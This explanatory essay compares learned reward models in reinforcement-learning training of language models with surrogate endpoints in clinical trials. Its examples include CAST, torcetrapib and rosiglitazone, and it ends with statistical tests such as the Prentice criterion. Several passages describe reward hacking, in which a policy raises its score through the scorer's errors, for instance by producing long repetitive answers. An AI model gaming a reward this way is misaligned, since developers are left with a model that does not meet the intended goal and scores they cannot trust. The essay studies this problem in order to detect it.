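# When a learned proxy reward carries information beyond the ground truth it imitates

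## Learned rewards, verifiable outcomes and surrogate endpoints

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the act, and an update makes high-scoring acts more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to improve their reasoning, programming and conversation. The reward can come from a program that checks the finished answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code, or from a second trained model that estimates how good the answer is. Many developers now combine the two, which raises the question of what an estimate can add once a check has determined whether the answer is right. Medical statisticians have long studied when a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, can replace or support the outcome a clinical trial is meant to assess, such as stroke or death. Much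 of their framework also applies to learned rewards.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop. The model receives a prompt and generates several responses, the reward function gives each response a number, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the better responses become likelier. The adjusted model then generates the next batch. Researchers call the model in this role the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. If $J$ is the average reward the policy earns, the rule for the adjustment, called the policy gradient, fits in one line:

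$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Moving $\theta$ along the gradient of the log-probability makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response did than expected, so the update makes the response more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Working systems add safeguards. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, gives an objective of this form that ignores any token (a word or word fragment) whose probability has shifted too far since the model generated it. Many recipes also penalize drift from the starting model.

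"Better than expected" presupposes an expectation. A reward of 0.7 may be a triumph on a brutal question and a fumble on an easy one, as Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its expectation from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does without the critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the critic is typically as large as the policy, so that dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation of training. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

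$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of four responses to a mathematics problem are right and get a reward of 1, and the other two are wrong and get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The right responses then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one of the four is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right response is therefore reinforced more strongly when it is rare.

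If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) give the probability that a group of $N$ responses contains both right and wrong ones, when each is right with probability $p$, as $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. For four responses, each with an even chance of being right, this is 87.5%. For a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, it is only about 15%, even with sixteen responses per prompt, the number in NVIDIA's model report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

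This loss affects training in practice. Verma describes a first run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only for the complete sentence. One model went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, while a smaller one went from 0.5% to 10%.

### Rewards from checks and rewards from models

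*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares learned and verifiable rewards. Training with either kind maximizes the average of some function of the response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that function is a check. In the simplest case it equals 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, and for code it may be a set of tests. The model usually writes out a chain of reasoning before the answer, but the check applies only to the answer. The result of the check is the response's verifiable outcome. This outcome differs from the intended goal, which is what the developers want, because code can pass its tests and still fail on untested inputs.

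In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model $R$ to reproduce their choices. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the usual assumption that the probability of preferring response $a_1$ to $a_0$ is $\sigma(R(a_1) - R(a_0))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Some developers instead use a general language model to grade responses, often against a written rubric. Others train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. All of these are learned rewards, because a trained model produces the score.

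Rewards for training language models came first from human preferences and later, for reasoning tasks, from checks. DeepSeek-R1, which made check-based rewards famous, used both in sequence. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), its training began with check-based rewards, and later stages used demonstrations and preferences to repair the model's language. Most recent combinations use different rewards for different tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following prompts, and a generative reward model (a language model that writes its evaluation) for tasks without a check. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a routing program sends each attempt to a rule,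 a rubric judge or both, and uses a judge whenever the rule-based check fails to run.

A learned reward is harder to explain when a check scores the same response than when it is used only on tasks without a check. *CogEvol* (2026), on a system that generates teaching material, scores slides by adding 0.6 times a judge model's grade of the rendered slide to 0.4 times the result of geometric rules about overlaps and overflowing tables. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recounts that training for the Qwen2.5-Math models added a reward model's score to a right-or-wrong check. GLM-5's developers blend three signals and argue for each. They say that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, that reward models that output a single number have low variance but invite reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores through the scorer's errors,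 and that generative reward models resist hacking better but fluctuate more. Other developers draw the opposite conclusion. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt for Mellum 2 had an unambiguous check, so its developers avoided a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal."

### True, surrogate and auxiliary endpoints

A clinical trial compares treatments by an endpoint, an event or measurement recorded for each patient. The true endpoint is the outcome investigators care about, often death or the onset of a disease. Measuring it may take years and thousands of patients, so investigators sometimes use an earlier or cheaper measurement in its place, called a surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as the accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown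 that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug for hypertension need only lower blood pressure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, states that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

Correlation with the true endpoint is not enough to make a good surrogate. Ellenberg cites drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Such heartbeats are a known sign of poor survival, yet the drugs were associated with higher mortality. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a strict definition in which a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. In practice, this requires that knowing the treatment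 does not help predict the true endpoint once the surrogate is known. Whether a surrogate meets the definition depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice observes that blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate when comparing drugs for hypertension but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

*Surrogate and auxiliary endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming, Prentice and colleagues, 1994) also describes a more modest role, that of an auxiliary endpoint, which is used alongside the true endpoint to make estimates more precise. For example, investigators might still record deaths but also use tumour growth when estimating the effect on survival. Because the auxiliary endpoint doesn't replace the true one, it need not pass the tests that a replacement must pass.

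The correspondence with the training of language models runs as follows.

| Clinical trial | Training of a language model |
|---|---|
| Patient | One response to a prompt |
| Treatment | A change of the policy |
| True endpoint | Verifiable outcome |
| Surrogate endpoint | Learned reward in place of the check |
| Auxiliary endpoint | Learned reward beside the check |

The analogy is loose in two important ways. Trials use surrogates because the true endpoint is slow and expensive to measure, whereas a mathematical answer can usually be checked easily as soon as the response is complete. A learned reward therefore lacks the usual justification for a surrogate and has to be justified by what it adds to the check. The verifiable outcome, which the table treats as the true endpoint, is also less definitive than death is in a trial, because a check measures the intended goal imperfectly and is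 therefore itself a surrogate for that goal.

### What a learned reward could add to a check

Let $V$ be the result of the check on a response, 1 or 0, and let $S$ be a learned reward whose developers trained it to predict $V$. Anyone who knows $V$ learns nothing further about $V$ from $S$. A score computed from a response cannot say more about that response's check result than the result itself. Where the two differ, $S$ is wrong about $V$. Write the difference as $e = S - V$, and suppose that a developer adds the learned reward to the check with some positive weight $\lambda$:

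$$V + \lambda S = (1+\lambda)V + \lambda e$$

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the common factor $1+\lambda$ does not affect the advantages. Only $e$, the learned reward's error in predicting the check, makes them differ from the advantages when training on the check alone. Adding the learned reward can therefore help only if that error contains useful information.

When the check gives every response in a group the same result, the learned reward alone determines the update. Suppose all four responses are wrong and the learned reward gives them 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The check alone would produce no update. With the learned reward added, the advantages are about +1.70, −0.73, −0.73 and −0.24, so training promotes a wrong response almost as strongly as it would the only right one in a group of four. Making $\lambda$ small does not prevent this, because $\lambda$ cancels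 when the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. The update is useful if the favoured response was closer to a solution, but not if it merely looked like one. Even random differences can move the policy. CogEvol adds a random jitter of ±0.03 to the advantages so that identical judge scores do not cancel the update, but on average this noise does not move the policy in a useful direction.

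Yet a model can sometimes do better on a check when it is trained on a different reward. The work on small search agents compared three reward functions over three random seeds. A reward for exact matches with the reference answer did worst at every seed, even when scored by exact matches, and a graded reward for word overlap with the reference did best. The graded reward was calculated from the right answer, which a learned reward doesn't have, so the result shows only that a finer signal can help.

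A learned reward might supply such a signal by pooling information from other responses during training. The check shows only whether this response passed, but how often similar responses pass also matters, because an update that makes a model more likely to write one argument makes it more likely to write similar ones. For example, a policy may guess the right number after faulty reasoning. The check returns 1, while a learned reward trained on many thousands of checked solutions could return something nearer the success rate of such reasoning. Ellenberg describes a medical counterpart in which many patients die of unrelated causes, so an earlier endpoint may measure the treatment's effect more precisely than survival does. PPO's critic also pools information, since it predicts rewards from past ones, and Verma warns that when its predictions drift, the advantages drift with them.

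A learned reward can also score the steps toward an answer, whereas a check needs the finished answer. Clay and colleagues tried this on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a model that solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with the check alone raised the figure to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the figure rose to 92.2%. The five results came from the problem's known solution, so the judge had guidance that a learned reward would lack on a new problem. The experiment shows how much accurate credit for steps can help, but it doesn't establish how accurate a learned reward can be.

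Finally, a learned reward may respond to something that the check leaves out. To do so, it needs a source of information other than check results, such as human preferences or a judge model's general knowledge. For example, a rule may reject a correct answer because it has an unexpected form. Step 3.5 Flash's developers report that model-based verifiers for science and mathematics beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. A check may also pass responses that satisfy every formal instruction but are still poor. To address this, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) kept the check and added a penalty for responses that a reward model scored below a threshold. The penalty worked best when the threshold for each prompt was the average score of eight responses from a much larger model. For coding agents, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a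 rubric-based reward model alongside the tests to choose which attempts to train on, and reports better behaviour during tasks and better results on new ones.

When a learned reward is meant to correct the verifiable outcome, that outcome cannot also serve as the true endpoint. Developers need another measure of the intended goal, or they may miss serious damage. For example, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for text to which a reference model assigned high probability, given only to responses that earned a reward from the verifiable check. The policy turned to long, repetitive answers, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

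## Clinical trials that surrogate endpoints misled

Several drugs have improved the measurement doctors were watching but left patients no better off, or worse off. The evidence is unusually good because randomized trials measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint under the same treatment. In each case the two had been correlated until someone intervened to change the surrogate, as a training run does when it raises a learned reward.

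### How a surrogate and an outcome come apart

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, sort these failures by cause. A treatment may reach the outcome by several routes, and only some of them pass through the surrogate. If every effect counts as positive when it is good for the patient, a simple sum expresses the idea:

$$\Delta T = \beta\,\Delta S + U$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and $\Delta S$ is its effect on the surrogate. The factor $\beta$ is the change in the true endpoint when something changes the surrogate by one unit and does nothing else. The term $U$ is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint through all other routes. Even a strong correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint does not determine $\beta$ or $U$.

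If the surrogate lies off the causal path, $\beta$ is zero. For example, yellow fingers correlate with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't prevent cancer. If the surrogate lies on one of several causal paths and the treatment acts only on that path, $\beta$ is positive but smaller than the correlation suggests, so the benefit is smaller than expected. A treatment may also work through a path that doesn't affect the surrogate. Then $\Delta S$ is near zero while $U$ is positive, and a trial that measures only the surrogate will miss a useful drug. Finally, a treatment may have effects outside the disease process, which can make $U$ negative enough to outweigh the benefit predicted from the surrogate.

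Fleming and DeMets think such outside effects are the most plausible explanation in most cases, and an insidious one because nobody anticipates them. They concede that they can only speculate about the cause of any particular failure, since knowledge of diseases and drugs is incomplete even in retrospect. A surrogate on the only causal path can still mislead if the treatment changes it too little, or too briefly, to matter to the patient.

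### Suppressed heartbeats and more deaths

After a heart attack, the lower chambers of the heart often produce extra beats. Patients with these arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, according to Fleming and DeMets. An extra beat can cause such a death by degenerating into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias without a trial of their effect on survival, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

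Confidence in this surrogate rested only partly on science. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's reconstruction, in which the FDA and drug companies jointly organized a conference to decide what evidence approval should require. Companies supported the cardiologist who led it. Most speakers favoured the cheaper endpoint, suppression of extra beats, and the conference endorsed it despite considerable disagreement among the experts present. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. Leefmann assumes without testing that Holman's account is correct.

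The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared encainide, flecainide and moricizine with placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. It randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so every participant had shown the desired response on the surrogate. Over a mean of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *final report cast study*, 1991). Sudden deaths, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Later results also showed a higher risk of death with moricizine.

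The drugs block sodium channels in heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes the leading proposal, which is that a slowed signal more easily circles back into tissue that has already recovered and excites it again, starting a new arrhythmia. A later loss of blood supply to the heart muscle and a buildup of the drug may also have contributed. The mechanism remains unsettled, but CAST best fits the pattern of outside effects because mortality more than doubled. If extra beats were only a sign of damaged muscle, as they may well be, suppressing them would have left mortality unchanged.

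The excess of nearly five deaths per hundred patients is not a direct estimate of how many people the drugs killed in ordinary use, because CAST enrolled survivors of heart attacks, while the approval covered patients with severe arrhythmias, for whom the dangers and possible benefits differ. Other rhythm drugs also improved heart rhythm but increased deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors gave to prevent the return of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. After a year, 50% of treated patients still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of control patients, but 2.9% of treated patients had died, compared with 0.8% of controls.

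### Denser bone and shock that resolved

Osteoporosis reduces bone mass, and patients with less bone suffer more fractures, so a drug that builds bone ought to prevent fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors prescribed it widely although the FDA had not approved it. Fleming and DeMets report a trial in which Riggs and colleagues gave fluoride or placebo to 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures. Over four years, fluoride raised the mineral density of the lower spine by 35%, but the women taking it had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24.

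Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the bone denser but brittle. Bone density predicts strength fairly well in bone formed without drugs, but not in bone formed during fluoride treatment. This too is an outside effect, because the drug damaged a property of bone that density does not measure, and the damage outweighed the benefit of the extra mass.

The drug 546C88 failed in intensive care, where the surrogate was much closer to the outcome. In septic shock, an infection lowers blood pressure dangerously, partly because the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. In *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023) describe a double-blind study of patients with severe sepsis in which the drug significantly improved the resolution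 of shock at 72 hours but increased mortality.

Doctors had an obvious reason to trust this surrogate, since shock is part of what kills these patients and they can see within three days whether it has resolved. But a drug that restores blood pressure by narrowing the vessels can also strain the heart or reduce blood flow to the organs too much. That would again be an outside effect, although this explanation is an inference from how such drugs act. The case is a warning for process rewards, because an intermediate state can come shortly before the outcome and still predict it poorly if the treatment reaches that state in an unusual way.

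### Better cholesterol without the benefit

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. People with more cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL) tend to have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density particles (HDL) tend to have less, so HDL cholesterol became known as "good" cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol between the two kinds of particle, so it was expected to lower LDL cholesterol and raise HDL cholesterol. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, also reports that blocking CETP had prevented atherosclerosis in rabbits.

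The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL, and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse. Their rate of major cardiovascular events was 1.25 times that of the comparison group, and their death rate was 1.58 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

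Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a paper sceptical of the HDL theory, notes that the drug raises blood pressure even in rats, which do not produce CETP, so that effect cannot come from blocking the protein. But blood pressure alone explains the deaths poorly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose systolic pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. A later analysis found more deaths among patients on torcetrapib with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate, which suggests aldosterone contributed. This is weak evidence, because the analysis compared patients by how they had reacted to the drug and not by random assignment.

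Off-target harm can explain why more patients died, but the improved cholesterol should still have prevented some deaths. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the side effects would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel the expected benefit and produce the observed harm. This estimate is crude because it simply adds percentages and uses the trial's 25% rise in cardiovascular events as the rise in mortality. Later CETP inhibitors give better evidence. Dalcetrapib did not raise blood pressure and still failed to reduce cardiovascular mortality. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* reports that evacetrapib also raised HDL without torcetrapib's off-target effects and did not improve outcomes. Torcetrapib's excess deaths therefore fit the pattern of outside effects, while the results for later drugs suggest that HDL cholesterol is not on the causal path.

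A trial reported in November 2026 is more troubling in one respect, because its surrogate had stronger support. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is another cholesterol-carrying particle, and its level depends largely on a person's genes. According to Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026), human genetics had long supported Lp(a) as a cause of cardiovascular disease. Such evidence is stronger than ordinary correlation because chance decides which genes a child inherits. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial tested the drug pelacarsen in 8,323 patients with established cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% on average but did not change the time to a major cardiovascular event, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

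No explanation is generally accepted yet. Lp(a) may matter less than the genetic studies implied. Alternatively, lowering Lp(a) for a few years may come too late for arteries that are already diseased, whereas genes act over a lifetime. In that case $\beta$ would be real for one intervention, being born with low Lp(a), and close to zero for another, taking a drug in late middle age. Either way, good evidence that the surrogate causes the outcome was not enough to predict this treatment's effect.

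### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone lowers blood glucose in type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European Medicines Agency in 2000, based on short trials that measured glucose and HbA1c, a form of haemoglobin whose level reflects average glucose over several weeks. Regulators trusted HbA1c because laboratories can measure it reproducibly and because poor glucose control is associated with diabetic complications.

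*Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) uses rosiglitazone as its main example of how a surrogate can mislead. The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for six years and found that adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce hospital admissions and deaths from cardiovascular causes, and that admissions for heart failure increased. Pooled analyses of other trials had meanwhile raised the suspicion that the drug caused heart attacks.

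How much harm the case shows depends on which of these findings one means. Ciani and colleagues write that rosiglitazone left the market in 2010, which is true of Europe. In the United States, the FDA restricted the drug, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after an independent re-examination of RECORD's data found no higher risk of heart attack or death than with standard diabetes drugs. The increase in heart failure, a serious side effect, still stands. The drug also improved its surrogate for years without the cardiovascular benefit that patients might have expected. That missing benefit fits the pattern in which the surrogate lies on only one of several causal paths, since glucose is only one contributor to heart disease. The heart failure is an effect outside the surrogate's path.

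Even so, the affair led the FDA to require studies of clinical outcomes for drugs that lower HbA1c, to rule out cardiovascular harm (Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues, 2014, *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*).

### A benefit that the surrogate missed

Surrogates can also make a good treatment look useless. In chronic granulomatous disease, a rare immune disorder, white blood cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them, because they fail to produce the necessary burst of reactive oxygen, including superoxide. Children with the disease suffer repeated and often life-threatening infections. Researchers expected interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, to restore superoxide production, and they first planned a trial with a placebo period too short to measure anything except superoxide and the killing of bacteria.

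Before the trial began, its designers lengthened it so that they could count serious infections. Fleming and DeMets report that interferon gamma reduced the rate of these infections by 70%, although neither laboratory measure changed detectably. The drug evidently worked through a mechanism that the surrogates did not capture. Under the original plan, the investigators would have had good reason to abandon an effective treatment.

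### The same patterns in a learned reward

Each pattern has a plausible counterpart in the training of a language model. The examples in the right-hand column are constructed ones.

| Causal pattern | Clinical case | Counterpart in a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | HDL cholesterol, judging by torcetrapib's successors | The scorer favours a confident tone, which correct solutions tend to have. Training changes the tone and nothing else. |
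| The surrogate is on one path of several | Rosiglitazone | The scorer detects slips in calculation. Training removes them, but the policy misreads as many questions as before. |
| The treatment works by a route the surrogate misses | Interferon gamma | The policy learns a valid method absent from the scorer's training data. More answers pass the check and the score stays flat. |
| The treatment has effects outside the disease process | CAST, torcetrapib, fluoride, 546C88 | Training for highly rated steps makes solutions longer, and more of them hit the length limit before they reach an answer. |

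In medicine, the danger arises when someone relies on the surrogate in place of the outcome. A learned reward used alongside a check is safer, though how much safer depends on the pattern of error. The interferon error, in which the surrogate misses a real improvement, matters much less because the check still rewards the improvement. Longer solutions that run out of space fail the check, which counteracts the harm. But when the responses in a group all fail or all pass, the learned reward again acts in place of the outcome, and a preference for confident tone can steer the policy unopposed. The check also doesn't protect against side effects it doesn't measure, such as insecure code that passes its tests.

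Fleming and DeMets also worry that finasteride, a drug then being tested for preventing prostate cancer, might change the error rate of the trial's measurement without changing the disease. The trial counted cancers found by biopsy. Finasteride shrinks the prostate and alters its texture, which could change how often a biopsy gives a false positive, and it also affects the blood marker that leads doctors to order biopsies. Learned rewards typically have a similar problem, because a policy can change a scorer's error rate through reward hacking. A policy is more likely to do this than a drug, because each update favours whatever raised the score, including errors, and enough such updates lead to over-optimization.

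### How typical the failures are

We can't estimate from these cases how often surrogate endpoints mislead, because Fleming and DeMets collected theirs as a warning, and a misleading surrogate is discovered only when someone runs a trial that measures the true endpoint. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) cites FDA figures showing that 45% of new drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2012 relied on surrogates. The few well-known failures could be rare exceptions, or there could be more among the surrogates that nobody has checked.

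Ciani and colleagues state that trials with a surrogate as their primary outcome overestimate benefits by more than 40%, with an adjusted ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). The figure comes from a 2013 *BMJ* study by Ciani, Buyse, Garside and others, which compared effect sizes between randomized trials with surrogate outcomes and trials with final outcomes that matter to patients. An odds ratio is the factor by which a treatment multiplies the odds of a good result. If the final-outcome trials found a factor of 1.2, a ratio of 1.46 would mean a factor of about 1.75 in the surrogate trials.

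"Overestimate" is a strong word for this result. A drug's effects on cholesterol and on heart attacks are different quantities, and a drug will often have a larger effect on cholesterol, which it acts on more directly, even when cholesterol is a sound surrogate. The comparison is also between different trials, so differences in treatments or patients may account for part of the gap despite the adjustment, and the interval reaches almost to 1, which would mean no difference. The figure supports the modest conclusion that a reader who takes the size of a surrogate effect for the size of the patient's benefit will, on average, expect too much. It doesn't measure how often surrogates get the direction wrong.

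Fleming and DeMets tallied the results of 16 major AIDS trials that measured both CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and progression to AIDS or death. The CD4 count was significantly favourable in seven of the eight trials in which treatment improved the clinical outcome, but also in six of the eight in which it did not. Nearly half of the 13 favourable CD4 results were therefore misleading. The CD4 count predicts well which patients will fall ill, as Ellenberg points out, so its weakness lay in judging treatments. The amount of virus in the blood was a better measure, and Ayupova and colleagues call a reduction in it a reliable predictor of slower progression.

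Other surrogates have been reliable for particular treatments. Fleming and DeMets, who criticise surrogates in general, accept blood pressure as a surrogate when testing low-dose diuretics, which reduced strokes and heart attacks in a large trial of older patients. An earlier programme that began treatment with diuretics had cut total mortality by 17% among people with mild hypertension. In the same month that Lp(a) lost support, results for another drug supported LDL cholesterol as a surrogate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that inclisiran, which lowers LDL, reduced these events when added to standard treatment.

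How well cholesterol predicts mortality also depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and older drugs, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Using either result to judge the other treatments would have led to a mistake, either rejecting simvastatin or approving treatments with no overall benefit. Similarly, a learned reward may be reliable for choosing among an existing policy's outputs, or for one training recipe, without being reliable for the next recipe.

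Professionals are also cautious about surrogates. Schievink and colleagues asked 74 people from regulators, universities and the drug industry to rate the accuracy of several surrogates on a five-point scale. Blood pressure, as a surrogate for cardiovascular outcomes, scored 3.6 and was the only one respondents considered at least moderately accurate. HbA1c scored 2.6. Even blood pressure can mislead. The same paper cites the drug aliskiren, which lowered blood pressure but increased the risk of stroke in a trial called ALTITUDE.

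## Statistical tests of whether a surrogate can stand in for an outcome

The surrogates in the failed trials had correlated with the outcome, so statisticians needed a stricter test than correlation. They have proposed several since 1989, and most also work for a learned reward. A developer can easily collect the data for these tests by sampling responses from two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in training) and recording the learned reward and the check result for each response.

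These tests show whether the learned reward has kept its relation to success so far. They are worth running even when a developer knows from the check results whether training raised the success rate, because the learned reward also steers training where the check gives no guidance, for example in groups whose responses all fail or on tasks without a check.

### The Prentice criterion

Let $Z$ be the treatment, 0 for the control and 1 for the new drug. Let $S$ be the surrogate and $T$ the true endpoint, with $T=1$ for a good outcome. The chance of a good outcome under each treatment is an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

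$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\; P(S=s \mid Z)$$

A treatment can therefore change the outcome by changing how often each surrogate value occurs, or by changing the chance of a good outcome at a given surrogate value. The Prentice criterion allows only changes in how often the values occur:

$$P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z) = P(T=1 \mid S=s)$$

Prentice stated this condition for death rates over time, given the surrogate's whole history up to each moment, but the same logic applies to a single measurement. If the condition holds, a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome either.

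*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) shows that, contrary to popular belief, the criterion alone doesn't support the reverse inference, from a change in the surrogate to a change in the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and its changes must not cancel out. Suppose that, for both checkpoints, 80% of responses are right whether they score 0.7 or 0.9. Training that moves responses from 0.7 to 0.9 satisfies the criterion and raises the average score, but adds no right answers.

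Prentice's main example concerns mammography. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of women diagnosed with advanced breast cancer, without waiting for deaths. To meet the criterion, the definition of "advanced" must satisfy two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, since screening might otherwise change their risk, and narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened. (Day and Duffy later argued, controversially, that such a surrogate can even measure the benefit of screening more precisely than deaths do.) Developers who use a learned reward to pass or fail responses face the same difficulty, because training can change the mix of responses within each group.

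For a learned reward, the criterion means that once the score is known, knowing which checkpoint wrote a response doesn't help predict whether the response is right. A developer can test this with a regression that predicts correctness from the score, the checkpoint, and their interaction. If the checkpoint and interaction terms are zero, a score of 0.8 implies the same success rate before and after training. The criterion fails if 80% of responses with that score were right before training and only 65% are right afterward. The policy may have learned to produce something that the scorer overrates.

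Passing this test doesn't validate the surrogate, because a test can also miss a real difference when there is too little data. Suppose that, among responses with a certain score, the true success rate has fallen from 70% to 60%. With 100 such responses from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, and a test at the usual 5% level would miss the fall about two times in three. With 1,000 from each, the test would almost always detect the fall.

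Large samples are easier to collect from language models than in medicine, although responses to the same prompt resemble one another and so add less information than responses to different prompts. The test still has little power on very hard prompts. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand responses contain only about ten correct ones, and on such prompts the learned reward is most often the only signal. On easier prompts, with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The estimated gap in success rates at equal scores, with its confidence interval, is therefore more useful than a pass or fail.

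Researchers who apply Prentice's ideas usually also require that the treatment significantly affect both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues point out in *A perspective on surrogate endpoints in controlled clinical trials* that this excludes trials in which neither changed, even though they may be consistent with a good surrogate. A training change that moved neither the score nor the success rate would be similarly informative.

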